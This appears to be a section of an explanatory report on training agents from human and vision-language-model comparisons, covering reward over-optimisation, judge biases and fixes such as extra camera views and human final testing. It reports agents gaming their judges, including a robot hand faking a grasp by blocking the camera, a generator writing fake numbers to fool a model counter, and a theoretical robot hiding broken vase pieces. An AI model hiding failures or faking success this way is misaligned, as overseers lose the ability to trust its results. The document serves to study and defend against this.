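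During training, realistic pictures of animals turned into artistic drawings. The highest-rated images in the predictor's data were mostly artwork, so the predictor had picked up a real pattern in people's ratings. But rating a painting highly doesn't mean wanting every photograph turned into one. The change suits a user who wants attractive pictures of any kind, but not one who wants a realistic wolf. The effect also spread beyond the training prompts to other animals and, to a lesser degree, to everyday objects.

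The effect of even longer training on this predictor is less clear, because Black and colleagues took their examples from hand-picked versions of the generator, the last ones saved before the images began to deteriorate. They do show a generator collapsing into meaningless noise, but it was rewarded for producing images that are hard to compress. Noise meets that goal, so the collapse shows a badly chosen goal rather than errors in a learned reward.

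In another experiment, which comes closer to measuring over-optimisation, the researchers trained a generator on ImageReward, a model of human preferences, and checked the results with the aesthetic predictor. For one of the four prompts, "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score began to drop within 25,000 scored images. They describe the over-optimisation as neither severe nor unreasonably fast. Checking one model with another takes little effort, but the second model has errors of its own, and no person confirmed that the wolf pictures looked worse. Some more recent generators with high reward scores produce overexposed pictures, which is another sign of the problem.

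An embodied agent with an aesthetic predictor as its reward would have the same incentive to exploit the predictor's errors, but fewer ways to do it. An image generator can produce almost any arrangement of pixels, whereas a camera robot can only photograph what is in front of it, so it can't turn a living room into an oil painting. It could still learn to seek out a particular kind of light or object that raises the score, even when it is supposed to photograph something else. In Minecraft, the predictor's scores might be unreliable from the start, since people probably rated few pictures of worlds made of blocks.

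An image generator receives one score for each finished image, but an embodied agent usually collects rewards step by step, so it can exploit a tiny error thousands of times in one attempt. The numbers from language models don't transfer to embodied agents. Gao and colleagues found that their reward models barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, while Hopper learned its backflip from 900. But the same general pattern appeared in the three Atari games with frozen reward models, where the learned reward rose while the game score fell.

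### Knowing when to stop

The learned reward keeps rising after the behaviour has begun to get worse, so it cannot show when to stop training. Black and colleagues decided when to stop by looking at the images.

A more systematic approach would be to save the policy at regular intervals and have judges compare the newest version with an earlier one, without knowing which is which. Training continues as long as the newer version clearly wins. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error on the newer version's share of wins is about 10 percentage points, so it is almost certainly better if it wins 65 times but may not be if it wins 53. Judging 100 pairs takes about seven minutes for short clips that need four seconds each, but more than eight hours for whole waterfall attempts that need five minutes each, which limits how often a team can run this check.

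Stopping prevents further damage but leaves the reward model's errors in place. To improve the agent further, a team can add the new comparisons to the reward model's data, return to the best saved version of the agent and resume training. The check works only if the judges can see what matters, since they can prefer a newer version that has only learned to look better on video.

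## Can an agent win the comparison without doing the task?

An agent can win comparisons without doing the task if the judge sees only part of what happened. At OpenAI, judges watched videos of a simulated robot meant to grasp objects. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. A flat image gives little sense of depth, so fingers in front of an object can look much like fingers around it.

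If judges preferred the fake grasp, the reward model correctly predicted their answers when it gave the fake a high score. Even if judges can't tell a fake grasp from a real one, both get the same score, and training favours whichever the robot can do more reliably. Holding a hand in front of an object is much easier than picking the object up.

On Atari, fresh comparisons kept agents from exploiting the reward model because judges could see that the overrated behaviour was bad. But more comparisons of the hand from the same angle would have reinforced the fake grasp's high score, because judges would have kept choosing it. Hiring more judges would not have helped either, since they would all have seen the same misleading image.

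OpenAI addressed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easy to estimate and let judges tell a real grasp from a fake one. The blog post covers the case in a few sentences and a short animation, with no figures for how often judges were fooled or how often the robot grasped the object after the lines were added. The case shows that a robot can learn to mislead its judges, but not how common this is.

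### What a judge cannot see

Events outside the frame are the simplest problem. In one of the robot tasks used by Christiano and colleagues, judges had to check whether a pendulum was pointing up, but it sometimes left the screen. Judges were told to prefer a visibly upright pendulum to one off screen, but the instructions did not cover the choice between a visibly fallen pendulum and one off screen. Answering "can't tell" removed that pair from the data, so the reward model learned nothing about whether leaving the screen was better or worse than falling.

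Some problems are invisible even when the whole robot is in view. The standard rewards for these tasks penalise large torques, the turning forces at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed these penalties because judges cannot see torque. That made it fairer to compare the standard rewards with human feedback, but a real robot trained only on how its movements look could wear out its motors while moving gracefully.

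A clip can also end before the consequences of an action appear, or begin after the important event. On Atari, judges sometimes saw a clip that began after the agent had died. Judges were instructed to treat this as average play unless the clip might include a frame of the death. The rule stops them from penalizing a clip for something that happened earlier, but it also means the death counts against the agent only if another clip shows it.

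A picture alone doesn't show whether the agent built the waterfall in it. The official task wording, quoted in *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (2021), requires the agent to have built it.

In BuildVillageHouse, the agent must not damage the village, but it could break that rule and still win. For example, an agent might build a handsome house beside a field of crops and keep jumping on the field while looking up at the roof to place blocks. In Minecraft, this ruins the crops. If the agent then shows the house from all sides with the field behind the camera, the judge won't see the damage and may prefer this house to a plainer one whose builder left the crops alone.

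In this example, the video shows what the player sees, so the agent controls the camera. Training could therefore reinforce looking away from damage, even if the agent has no plan to deceive anyone. Attempts in which the agent happened to turn towards the field would lose comparisons more often, so the policy would gradually turn that way less.

### A theory of judging from partial evidence

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what RLHF learns when the judge sees only part of what happened. They assume that the judge considers everything that could have produced the video, assigns each possibility a probability, and compares the resulting averages. Ordinary RLHF ignores this step and treats the answers as if the judge had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons, it therefore learns

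apparent value = average true value of what the judge thinks may have happened

The two kinds of error are

overestimation = max(0, apparent value − true value)

underestimation = max(0, true value − apparent value)

A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if human evaluators, on average, overestimate it more than the truly best policy and it also looks better to them than that policy does. An agent that hides a mistake is an example. A policy shows *overjustification* if evaluators, on average, underestimate it less than the truly best policy but its true value is lower. An agent that wastes effort proving it did good work is an example.

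Assuming that the same events always produce the same video, Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF ranks a worse policy above the best one, the worse policy must show at least one of these faults. A policy's apparent value equals its true value plus its overestimation minus its underestimation, so a policy that is worse but looks better must have more overestimation or less underestimation than the best one.

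The original examples involve a software agent that installs programs while the judge reads a log, but the same numbers work for a household robot. Suppose a robot sets a table in front of the camera, which is worth 1. It can then try to fetch a vase from the next room, but it drops the vase half the time. The total is 11 if it puts the vase on the table, −4 if it drops the vase and brings back the pieces, and −5 if it drops the vase and hides the pieces. A judge who sees neither a vase nor pieces thinks it equally likely that the robot never tried (1) and that it hid the pieces (−5), so this outcome seems worth (1 − 5) / 2 = −2.

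| Plan | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Only set the table | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Fetch the vase and show any pieces | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Fetch the vase and hide any pieces | 3.0 | 4.5 |

An agent trained with RLHF learns to hide the pieces of a broken vase. The judge rates a hidden failure at −2 and a visible one at −4, so hiding scores better even though the judge half suspects it. Leaving the pieces visible would score higher only if the judge were more than 83 percent sure that a missing vase meant hidden pieces. In small experiments with a simulated judge, the learned behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted.

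Suppose the robot can instead water the plants next door, which raises the total from 1 to 6. Half the time it knocks over a pot, the judge hears the crash, and the total falls to 0. If it doesn't knock over a pot, the judge sees and hears nothing, just as if the robot had never tried. The robot can carry back a freshly watered plant as proof, but this lowers the total by 1. If the judge sees no proof and hears no crash, a sceptical judge thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the robot watered the plants, and a trusting judge thinks there is a 90 percent chance.

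| Plan | True value | Apparent value to sceptical judge | Apparent value to trusting judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only set the table | 1.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Water the plants | 3.0 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| Water the plants and bring proof | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The robot learns to waste effort on bringing proof when it is trained on the sceptical judge's answers, and not to water the plants at all when it is trained on the trusting judge's. Telling judges to be more or less suspicious would therefore not solve the problem in general. A judge who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the robot behaved would value each policy correctly on average, but Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

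Real people do not average over every possible explanation. Lang and colleagues consider their assumptions optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad. That seems plausible for the robot hand, where judges may not have considered that the grasp could be fake.

### When is looking good enough?

The fake grasp was a failure because the robot's task was to hold the object, and the video was only evidence that it did. When the goal is appearance, as in an animated film, a hand that only seems to hold the object might be acceptable, and pleasing the judge can amount to doing the task.

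One way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether the judge would make the same choice after learning everything relevant and taking time to look. For the composition of the picture in MakeWaterfall, the judge usually would, because the whole picture is visible, and the composition's apparent value is then also its true value. If the agent chose an angle that hides a bare hillside, most judges would not feel cheated, since photographers do the same.

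A judge can still choose the wrong picture. A judge in a hurry may choose a striking picture but prefer the other one after a longer look. The judge would also change the verdict after learning that the agent had photographed a natural waterfall, as the imitation agent described by Shah and colleagues could have done.

A waterfall that looks beautiful from one spot and messy from everywhere else is a less clear case. The agent gets a good picture, but the task also asks for a beautiful waterfall. One good view may be enough if the waterfall exists only to be photographed, but the judge needs to see more of it if players will walk around it.

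For the village house, appearance is part of the goal and also evidence for the rest of it. A judge who sees the house from all sides can tell whether it matches its neighbours. But an attractive front is poor evidence that the door leads into a usable room, and no evidence that the crops survived.

The visible part of the goal can also outweigh the hidden part during training. Suppose judges would deduct five points for ruined crops but notice them in only one video out of ten. Ruining the crops then lowers the agent's score by half a point on average. If doing so lets the agent build a better-looking roof that adds one point, its average score still rises. This could happen even if the judges had excellent taste in roofs.

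### Measured cases

Most measurements of trained systems misleading people come from language models. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) concludes that training on an imperfect reward taught models to persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers and working programs, correctness increased, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the explanations were generally unconvincing, so evaluators said they were unsure. *RLHS* (2025) argues that chatbots giving advice have a similar incentive to mislead, because users usually rate the advice before they learn how their decision turned out.

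Few published cases show embodied agents fooling people, and the robot hand is still the clearest. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), the judge was a vision-language model, which often approved attempts at assembling a nut before the robot had finished. A policy trained on the model's judgments received high rewards without ever completing the task. So a robot can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes, but people might not have made the same ones.

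The shortage of reported cases is only weak evidence that the problem is rare. Many robotics experiments measure success with a program or a known reward, which would expose a fake grasp. But a project with a fuzzy goal may have only the judges' verdicts, which wouldn't reveal that the agent had fooled the judges.

### More views and later judgements

A second camera would probably have exposed the fake grasp. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) sets out rules for judging a robot using a front camera and a camera on each wrist. The front view shows the overall scene, while the wrist views show whether the fingers have closed properly and where they touch the object. If any view shows a failure that rules out success, it overrides the others.

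Such a rule is useful because judges can ignore a camera view that contradicts their first impression. *World Action Agent* (2026) describes a robot system that judged its fingers to be lined up with the sides of a pudding box, even though the side view showed the box out of line. The fingers closed on nothing. The judge was again a model, but a person comparing hundreds of videos could also overlook the side view.

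Footage from more cameras takes longer to watch and can still leave blind spots. Moving the camera between clips may help, because a hand that hides the gap from one angle will usually reveal it from another. Another option is to choose the most informative view automatically. *INSPECT* (2026) learns which views to choose during assembly work, and people rated its views of gearbox assemblies higher for verifiability. A policy that earns reward from the verdict should not choose the view, because training could then favour flattering views. In simulation, a designer can also remove the obstacle. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) made its robot arm transparent during training so that the arm would not block the judging model's view.

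Longer clips show more consequences of the agent's actions. If the clip had continued until the robot tried to lift the object, the fake grasp would have been obvious. But longer clips take more of the judge's time, and a longer video of the village house would still not show the crops if the agent never looked at them.

*RLHS* collects feedback after a simulation has shown the outcome of a decision. A similar approach could work well in Minecraft, where the software could keep the world running after the attempt and then show the judge a tour of the village. For a real robot, the simulation would have to predict the outcome accurately, and some outcomes, such as worn-out motors, might take months to appear.

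### Questions, reasons and tools

Asking judges separate questions can keep an attractive result from hiding damage. In BASALT, judges answered questions about the house and also said which player caused the least harm. Milani and colleagues expect a random agent to score poorly on every question except the one about harm, since an agent that achieves little also damages little. A designer therefore can't use the answers about harm as the only reward.

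How the answers are combined matters too. *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) criticises rewards that let a high visual score make up for a failed task. A designer could instead treat damage as disqualifying, so that the roof counts only if the village is intact. But asking about damage separately doesn't give the judge new evidence, so a judge who never saw the field will still answer that the agent did no harm.

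Written reasons, which BASALT used to filter out careless judges, have the same limit. A careful judge who was fooled by the robot hand might write that the fingers were around the object and pass the check. Reasons are still useful if the designer asks what else could have produced the same evidence. If most judges mention the position of the fingers in the image, the designer might notice that the judges can't see depth.

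Judges also need a way to say that the evidence is missing. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) lets a model that assesses robots call an outcome unverifiable, and tells it that an agent's own claim is not visual proof. If the designer discards these unverifiable outcomes, an agent is not penalized for hiding a failure. Counting them as losses discourages hiding, but it also encourages the agent to waste effort on proof, like the robot that carried back the plant.

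A designer could also correct for the judge's uncertainty when fitting the reward. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, and it found the best behaviour in three. It failed in the case that corresponds to the vase, because a vase on the table looks the same whether or not the robot would have hidden the pieces, so the comparisons could not determine the value of each kind of success separately. The researchers also used a simulated judge whose beliefs they knew exactly. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the theory of such belief models further, but a designer would still have to find out what real judges believe.

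Tools can give judges the missing evidence, as the white lines did for depth. For the village house, a program could compare every block in the village before and after the attempt and highlight the damage. BASALT's evaluation rules let developers read information from the game that the agent is not allowed to use. A tool like this works only if the designer has thought of the damage in advance, and it can't determine whether the house is attractive. But it would let the judge compare the two houses knowing how much damage building each one did to the village.

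## Can a vision-language model replace the human judge?

A person can compare several hundred pairs of short clips in an hour, but judging whole attempts is much slower. Milani and colleagues report that the 3,049 comparisons in BEDD took 273 hours of work, including 56 hours for the 682 waterfall comparisons. Judges also answered detailed questions about each pair, giving 27,905 answers in total, at an average of about 35 seconds each. Even at that rate, a team that wanted the same number of answers about a new agent every week would need about seven full-time judges.

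A vision-language model, which takes images or video with text and answers in text, could make the comparisons instead of a person. The designer describes the goal in words, and software sends the model this description with two images or clips and asks which is better. The answers train the reward model as a person's would, and the policy trains on the learned reward as before.

### RL-VLM-F: comparing single images

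*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human judge with a vision-language model on seven simulated tasks, including balancing a pole, opening a drawer and folding a cloth. The system built on PEBBLE. It drew random pairs of single images from the agent's experience and prompted the model in two stages. The model first described each image and how well it met the goal. It then received its own description and answered 0 if the first image was better, 1 if the second was, and −1 if it found no clear difference, in which case the system discarded the pair. Skipping the first stage lowered success on three of the four tasks tested.

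On every one of the seven tasks except folding the cloth, the policies trained on the model's answers did at least as well as policies trained on comparisons from the simulator's own reward. They did better at sweeping a cube into a hole, perhaps because the simulator's reward includes credit for grasping the cube, which the task does not require.

On every task, asking the vision-language model for a score between 0 and 1 worked less well than asking it for comparisons. On the drawer task, it apparently gave most images a zero, so the reward model learned to predict zero everywhere. Papers still disagree about the best format. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) argues that absolute ratings make better use of a model's feedback, while *TrustRoboReward* (2026) reports that pairwise scores match human preferences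 better.

Wang and colleagues checked the model's answers against the simulator's reward rather than human judgments. The model was right more often than wrong on every task, and its accuracy generally rose as the two images differed more. This is a problem for fuzzy goals, where the most useful comparisons may be between similar results, such as two good waterfalls.

These goals were also easy to judge from a still image, which can show how far a drawer is open but not whether a backflip was smooth. In the three robot-arm tasks, the researchers made the arm invisible to help the model focus on the object, so the model could not have judged how gracefully the arm moved.

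### Ranking several images at once

People may struggle to rank five similar images, but software can request a full ranking from a model in one call. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, a study from August 2026, tests whether such lists train robots better than pairs do. It uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to lists by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The judge picks the best image, then the best of those left, and so on. If three images have scores R₁, R₂ and R₃, the probability of ranking them in that order is

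P(1, 2, 3) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂) + exp(R₃)) × exp(R₂) / (exp(R₂) + exp(R₃))

With scores of 2, 1 and 0, this gives 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486. With only two images, the formula is the same as Bradley–Terry. A designer can also split a ranking into all its pairs (ten for a list of five) and use Bradley–Terry on those.

The researchers had GPT-5.6 Luna judge still images from three simulated robot-arm tasks. In each of 182 rounds, it judged four pairs or four lists. The table shows average success over five training runs. It omits lists of three, which never performed best.

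| Judgements | Open drawer | Close door | Press button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, one call each | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Pairs, two-stage RL-VLM-F prompt | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| Lists of four, Plackett–Luce | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Lists of four, split into pairs | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| Lists of five, Plackett–Luce | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Lists of five, split into pairs | 89% | 47% | 7% |
| Oracle | 86% | 100% | 88% |

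Pairs did best on the drawer task and lists did best on the other two, but runs varied too much to establish a winner. On the door task, for example, the five runs with one call per pair ended at 0, 0, 20, 75 and 100 percent. Using the Plackett–Luce formula instead of splitting the same kind of list into pairs made no significant difference once the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

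Surprisingly, lists did not have a clearer advantage, even though four lists of five contain 40 pairs, ten times as many as the pairwise methods received. One possible reason is that the prompt required a complete ranking even when the differences were subtle, so the model may have guessed some of the order. RL-VLM-F's prompt, by contrast, allowed the model to decline to choose.

The choice of images seems to matter more than the format. With a single list of three images per round, success on the drawer task averaged 27 percent over three runs when the images were chosen at random and 93 percent when they came from different stages of the task. Each run took 182 model calls, compared with 728 for single-call pairs and 1,456 for RL-VLM-F.

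The oracle, which presumably used the simulator's own reward, did far better on the door and the button. Some of that gap may come from the small number of judgements rather than from mistakes in them. But the model also needed a lot of help. For the button, the prompt included instructions to look at how much of a grey shaft was still showing, and on which cue to use in a tie. A designer can write such instructions for a button because success has a visible sign that is easy to name, but there is no equivalent instruction for a beautiful waterfall.

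A person could compare 728 pairs of short clips in about an hour at the rate Ibarz and colleagues reported, so a model judge saves little labour on one training run of that size. It saves much more when researchers repeat an experiment. The eight methods with a model judge took 120 runs, each with its own judgements.

### Do models agree with people as well as people agree with each other?

A model's agreement with people is hard to interpret without knowing how much people agree with each other about the same items. Three studies had both people and models judge the same items, and give both figures. *R^3* (2026) used answers from a system that reasons about robot tasks in words. *Decompose, Verify, Evolve* (2026) used 3D reconstructions, rated on how faithfully they matched images of an object. *ImagenWorld* (2026) used generated images, rated on several qualities. In the table, percentages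 are shares of matching judgements, and the other figures are rank correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Items and quality | Model with people | One person with others |
|---|---|---|
| Robot-reasoning answers | 90–93% | 94.7% |
| Fidelity of 3D reconstructions | 86–87% | 94.9% |
| Generated images, visual flaws | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Generated images, aesthetic quality | 0.62 | 0.55 |

People did better on the first three rows, where there is something close to a correct answer. The 94.7 percent is slightly inflated, because each person's answer also helped decide the majority it was compared with. Checklists show the same pattern. In *MDMR-Bench* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro matched the majority human answer on 85 percent of checklist decisions about generated images. Its score was 0.64 after correction for chance agreement, while a similar measure of agreement among the people was 0.88.

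On aesthetic quality, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the average of two people's ratings better than a third person did. This may be because individual taste and carelessness move a person's rating away from the average, rather than because the model has better taste. A designer who wants the average taste might therefore prefer the model to a single person. But a correlation of 0.62 is only moderate, and the designer could also average several people's ratings.

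Agreement was also weaker on the best images. For images generated from text alone, the correlation between the model's overall ratings and people's was 0.81 for a weaker generator, Infinity, and 0.39 for the strongest, GPT-Image-1. People also agreed less with each other about the strongest generator's images, probably because nearly all the images were good. Judges would have the same difficulty with a successful agent, because nearly all its results would be good.

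Results also depend on the model. In *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (2026), the correlation between models' and people's rankings of images by overall preference ranged from 0.54 to 0.86. In *Can Vision Language Models Assess Graphic Design Aesthetics?* (2026), Qwen-VL-7B, an older open model, was right on 64 percent of aesthetic judgements overall but only 40 percent of those about the appeal of colours.

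*RoboReward* (2026) tested models on video of real robots and found that none did well across all tasks. In training, a real robot learned better from the paper's own reward model, which was trained on robot data, than from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but it learned best from rewards given by people. This training experiment directly measures how useful the rewards are for training, though its tasks were about completing something rather than doing it beautifully.

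Toy-brick designs are closer to Minecraft buildings. *BrickBench* (2026) collected 4,080 judgements from 102 people, who compared pairs of brick designs made by AI agents from the same prompt. A model judge was more decisive than the people, so the researchers had to rescale its ratings before comparing them with the human ones. In training, if a model judge always picks the waterfall that only 60 percent of people prefer, the gap between the two waterfalls' fitted scores keeps growing and the disagreement between people disappears from the data.

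### What else changes a model's verdict?

The order of the images can affect a model's verdict more than their quality does. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), swapping the order of two edited images reversed 60.9 percent of Qwen3.5's verdicts. Repeating the question with the images in the same order reversed only 10.5 percent, so randomness explains little of the effect. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) found that a Qwen model chose the first image in 44.8 percent of calls, compared with the 27.8 percent expected if position made no difference. Replacing the letters that labelled the images with neutral codes did not reduce this bias.

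Some models have a much smaller position bias. According to *EditReward* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash was right 55.3 percent of the time when the better image was on the left and 50.2 percent when it was on the right. People can have this bias too, and the drone's annotator may have had it.

Randomising the order of the two images prevents a consistent advantage for either, but it turns the judge's bias into noise. If a judge always picks the first image, its answers become random, and the reward model learns to score the images equally. Asking in both orders and keeping only the pairs where the judge picks the same image twice is safer, but it doubles the calls and would discard most pairs for a judge like Qwen3.5. The discarded pairs may include many of the close comparisons that matter most for a fuzzy goal.

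Training a model as a judge helps make it less sensitive to the order of the images but may not make it better at following the question. *VisionQ* (2026) moved every image along by one position. The original model chose the same image as before on 37 percent of questions, and the trained judge did so on 58 percent. However, changing the criterion in the question changed fewer of the trained judge's answers than the original model's. Such a judge might give much the same verdict whether the question was about a waterfall's location or its picture.

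Words in an image can also mislead a model. Black and colleagues trained an image generator to show a requested number of animals, using a vision-language model's descriptions to calculate the reward. The generator learned to write something like the number instead. One picture had "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. Black and colleagues don't report how often this happened, but a person counting the turtles would not have been fooled. An agent that could place signs in Minecraft could similarly label a trickle as a magnificent waterfall. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, found that manipulating images raised the scores given by every model they tested, and that changing the prompt did not remove the problem.

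A robot can change what the camera shows by moving into or out of view. Tu, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *AnyviewMeter* that a reward model's score can also change with the camera angle, even when the state of the task has not. On simulated tasks, using several views together reduced errors in estimated progress by 41 to 69 percent compared with scoring each view separately and averaging. In *ROVER* (2025), every method tested was worse at estimating progress from fixed outside cameras than from a camera on the robot's wrist. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, it took several trials with different camera positions to find tasks on which training worked at all.

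During training, the policy can learn to exploit any of these weaknesses, and fresh comparisons from the same model would repeat its mistakes.

### Filtering, checking and final testing

A model judge is most useful where its mistakes do little harm. For example, it could screen hundreds of waterfall attempts and pass on to people only those that seem to contain a finished waterfall. If it passes on a failure, a human judge loses a few minutes. Wrongly rejecting an unusual but beautiful waterfall is worse, because nobody will see it, so people should also look at a random sample of the rejects.

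A vision-language model could also compare each saved version of the policy with the last every night, which would take people too long if they had to watch whole waterfall attempts. Milani and colleagues see automated evaluation being used this way, to give developers quick feedback while they work on an agent. If the model suddenly started judging new versions to be worse, the team would have reason to watch the videos, although steady improvement would be weaker evidence that nothing had gone wrong.

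The checking model should differ from the one that supplied the reward, since the policy may have learned to exploit the reward model's errors. Different models may still share errors. In *VIF-Bench* (2026), all three model judges' ratings of image quality followed an automatic aesthetic predictor more closely than people's ratings did. *Projecting Beauty* (2026), which applies image models to 3D buildings and city scenes, warns that agreement among its five models is not evidence of accuracy, because no people have yet judged the scenes for beauty.

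People still have to decide what counts as good when a vision-language model does the judging. If the prompt only asks for a "beautiful waterfall", the model applies whatever standard it learned from its training data, and if the prompt is more detailed, someone has to choose the details. A designer can test the prompt by having several people compare a few hundred pairs of the current agent's attempts, then checking whether the model agrees with them as often as they agree with each other. The designer needs to repeat this test as the agent improves and its attempts become harder to tell apart.

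The final test also needs people, ideally ones whose answers weren't used in training. They should compare the finished agent's attempts with those of its starting version and of human players, without knowing which is which. Some pairs should be ones where the model strongly favoured the finished agent. If people choose the other attempt in many of these pairs, the agent has probably learned to get good ratings from the model rather than to do what people prefer.
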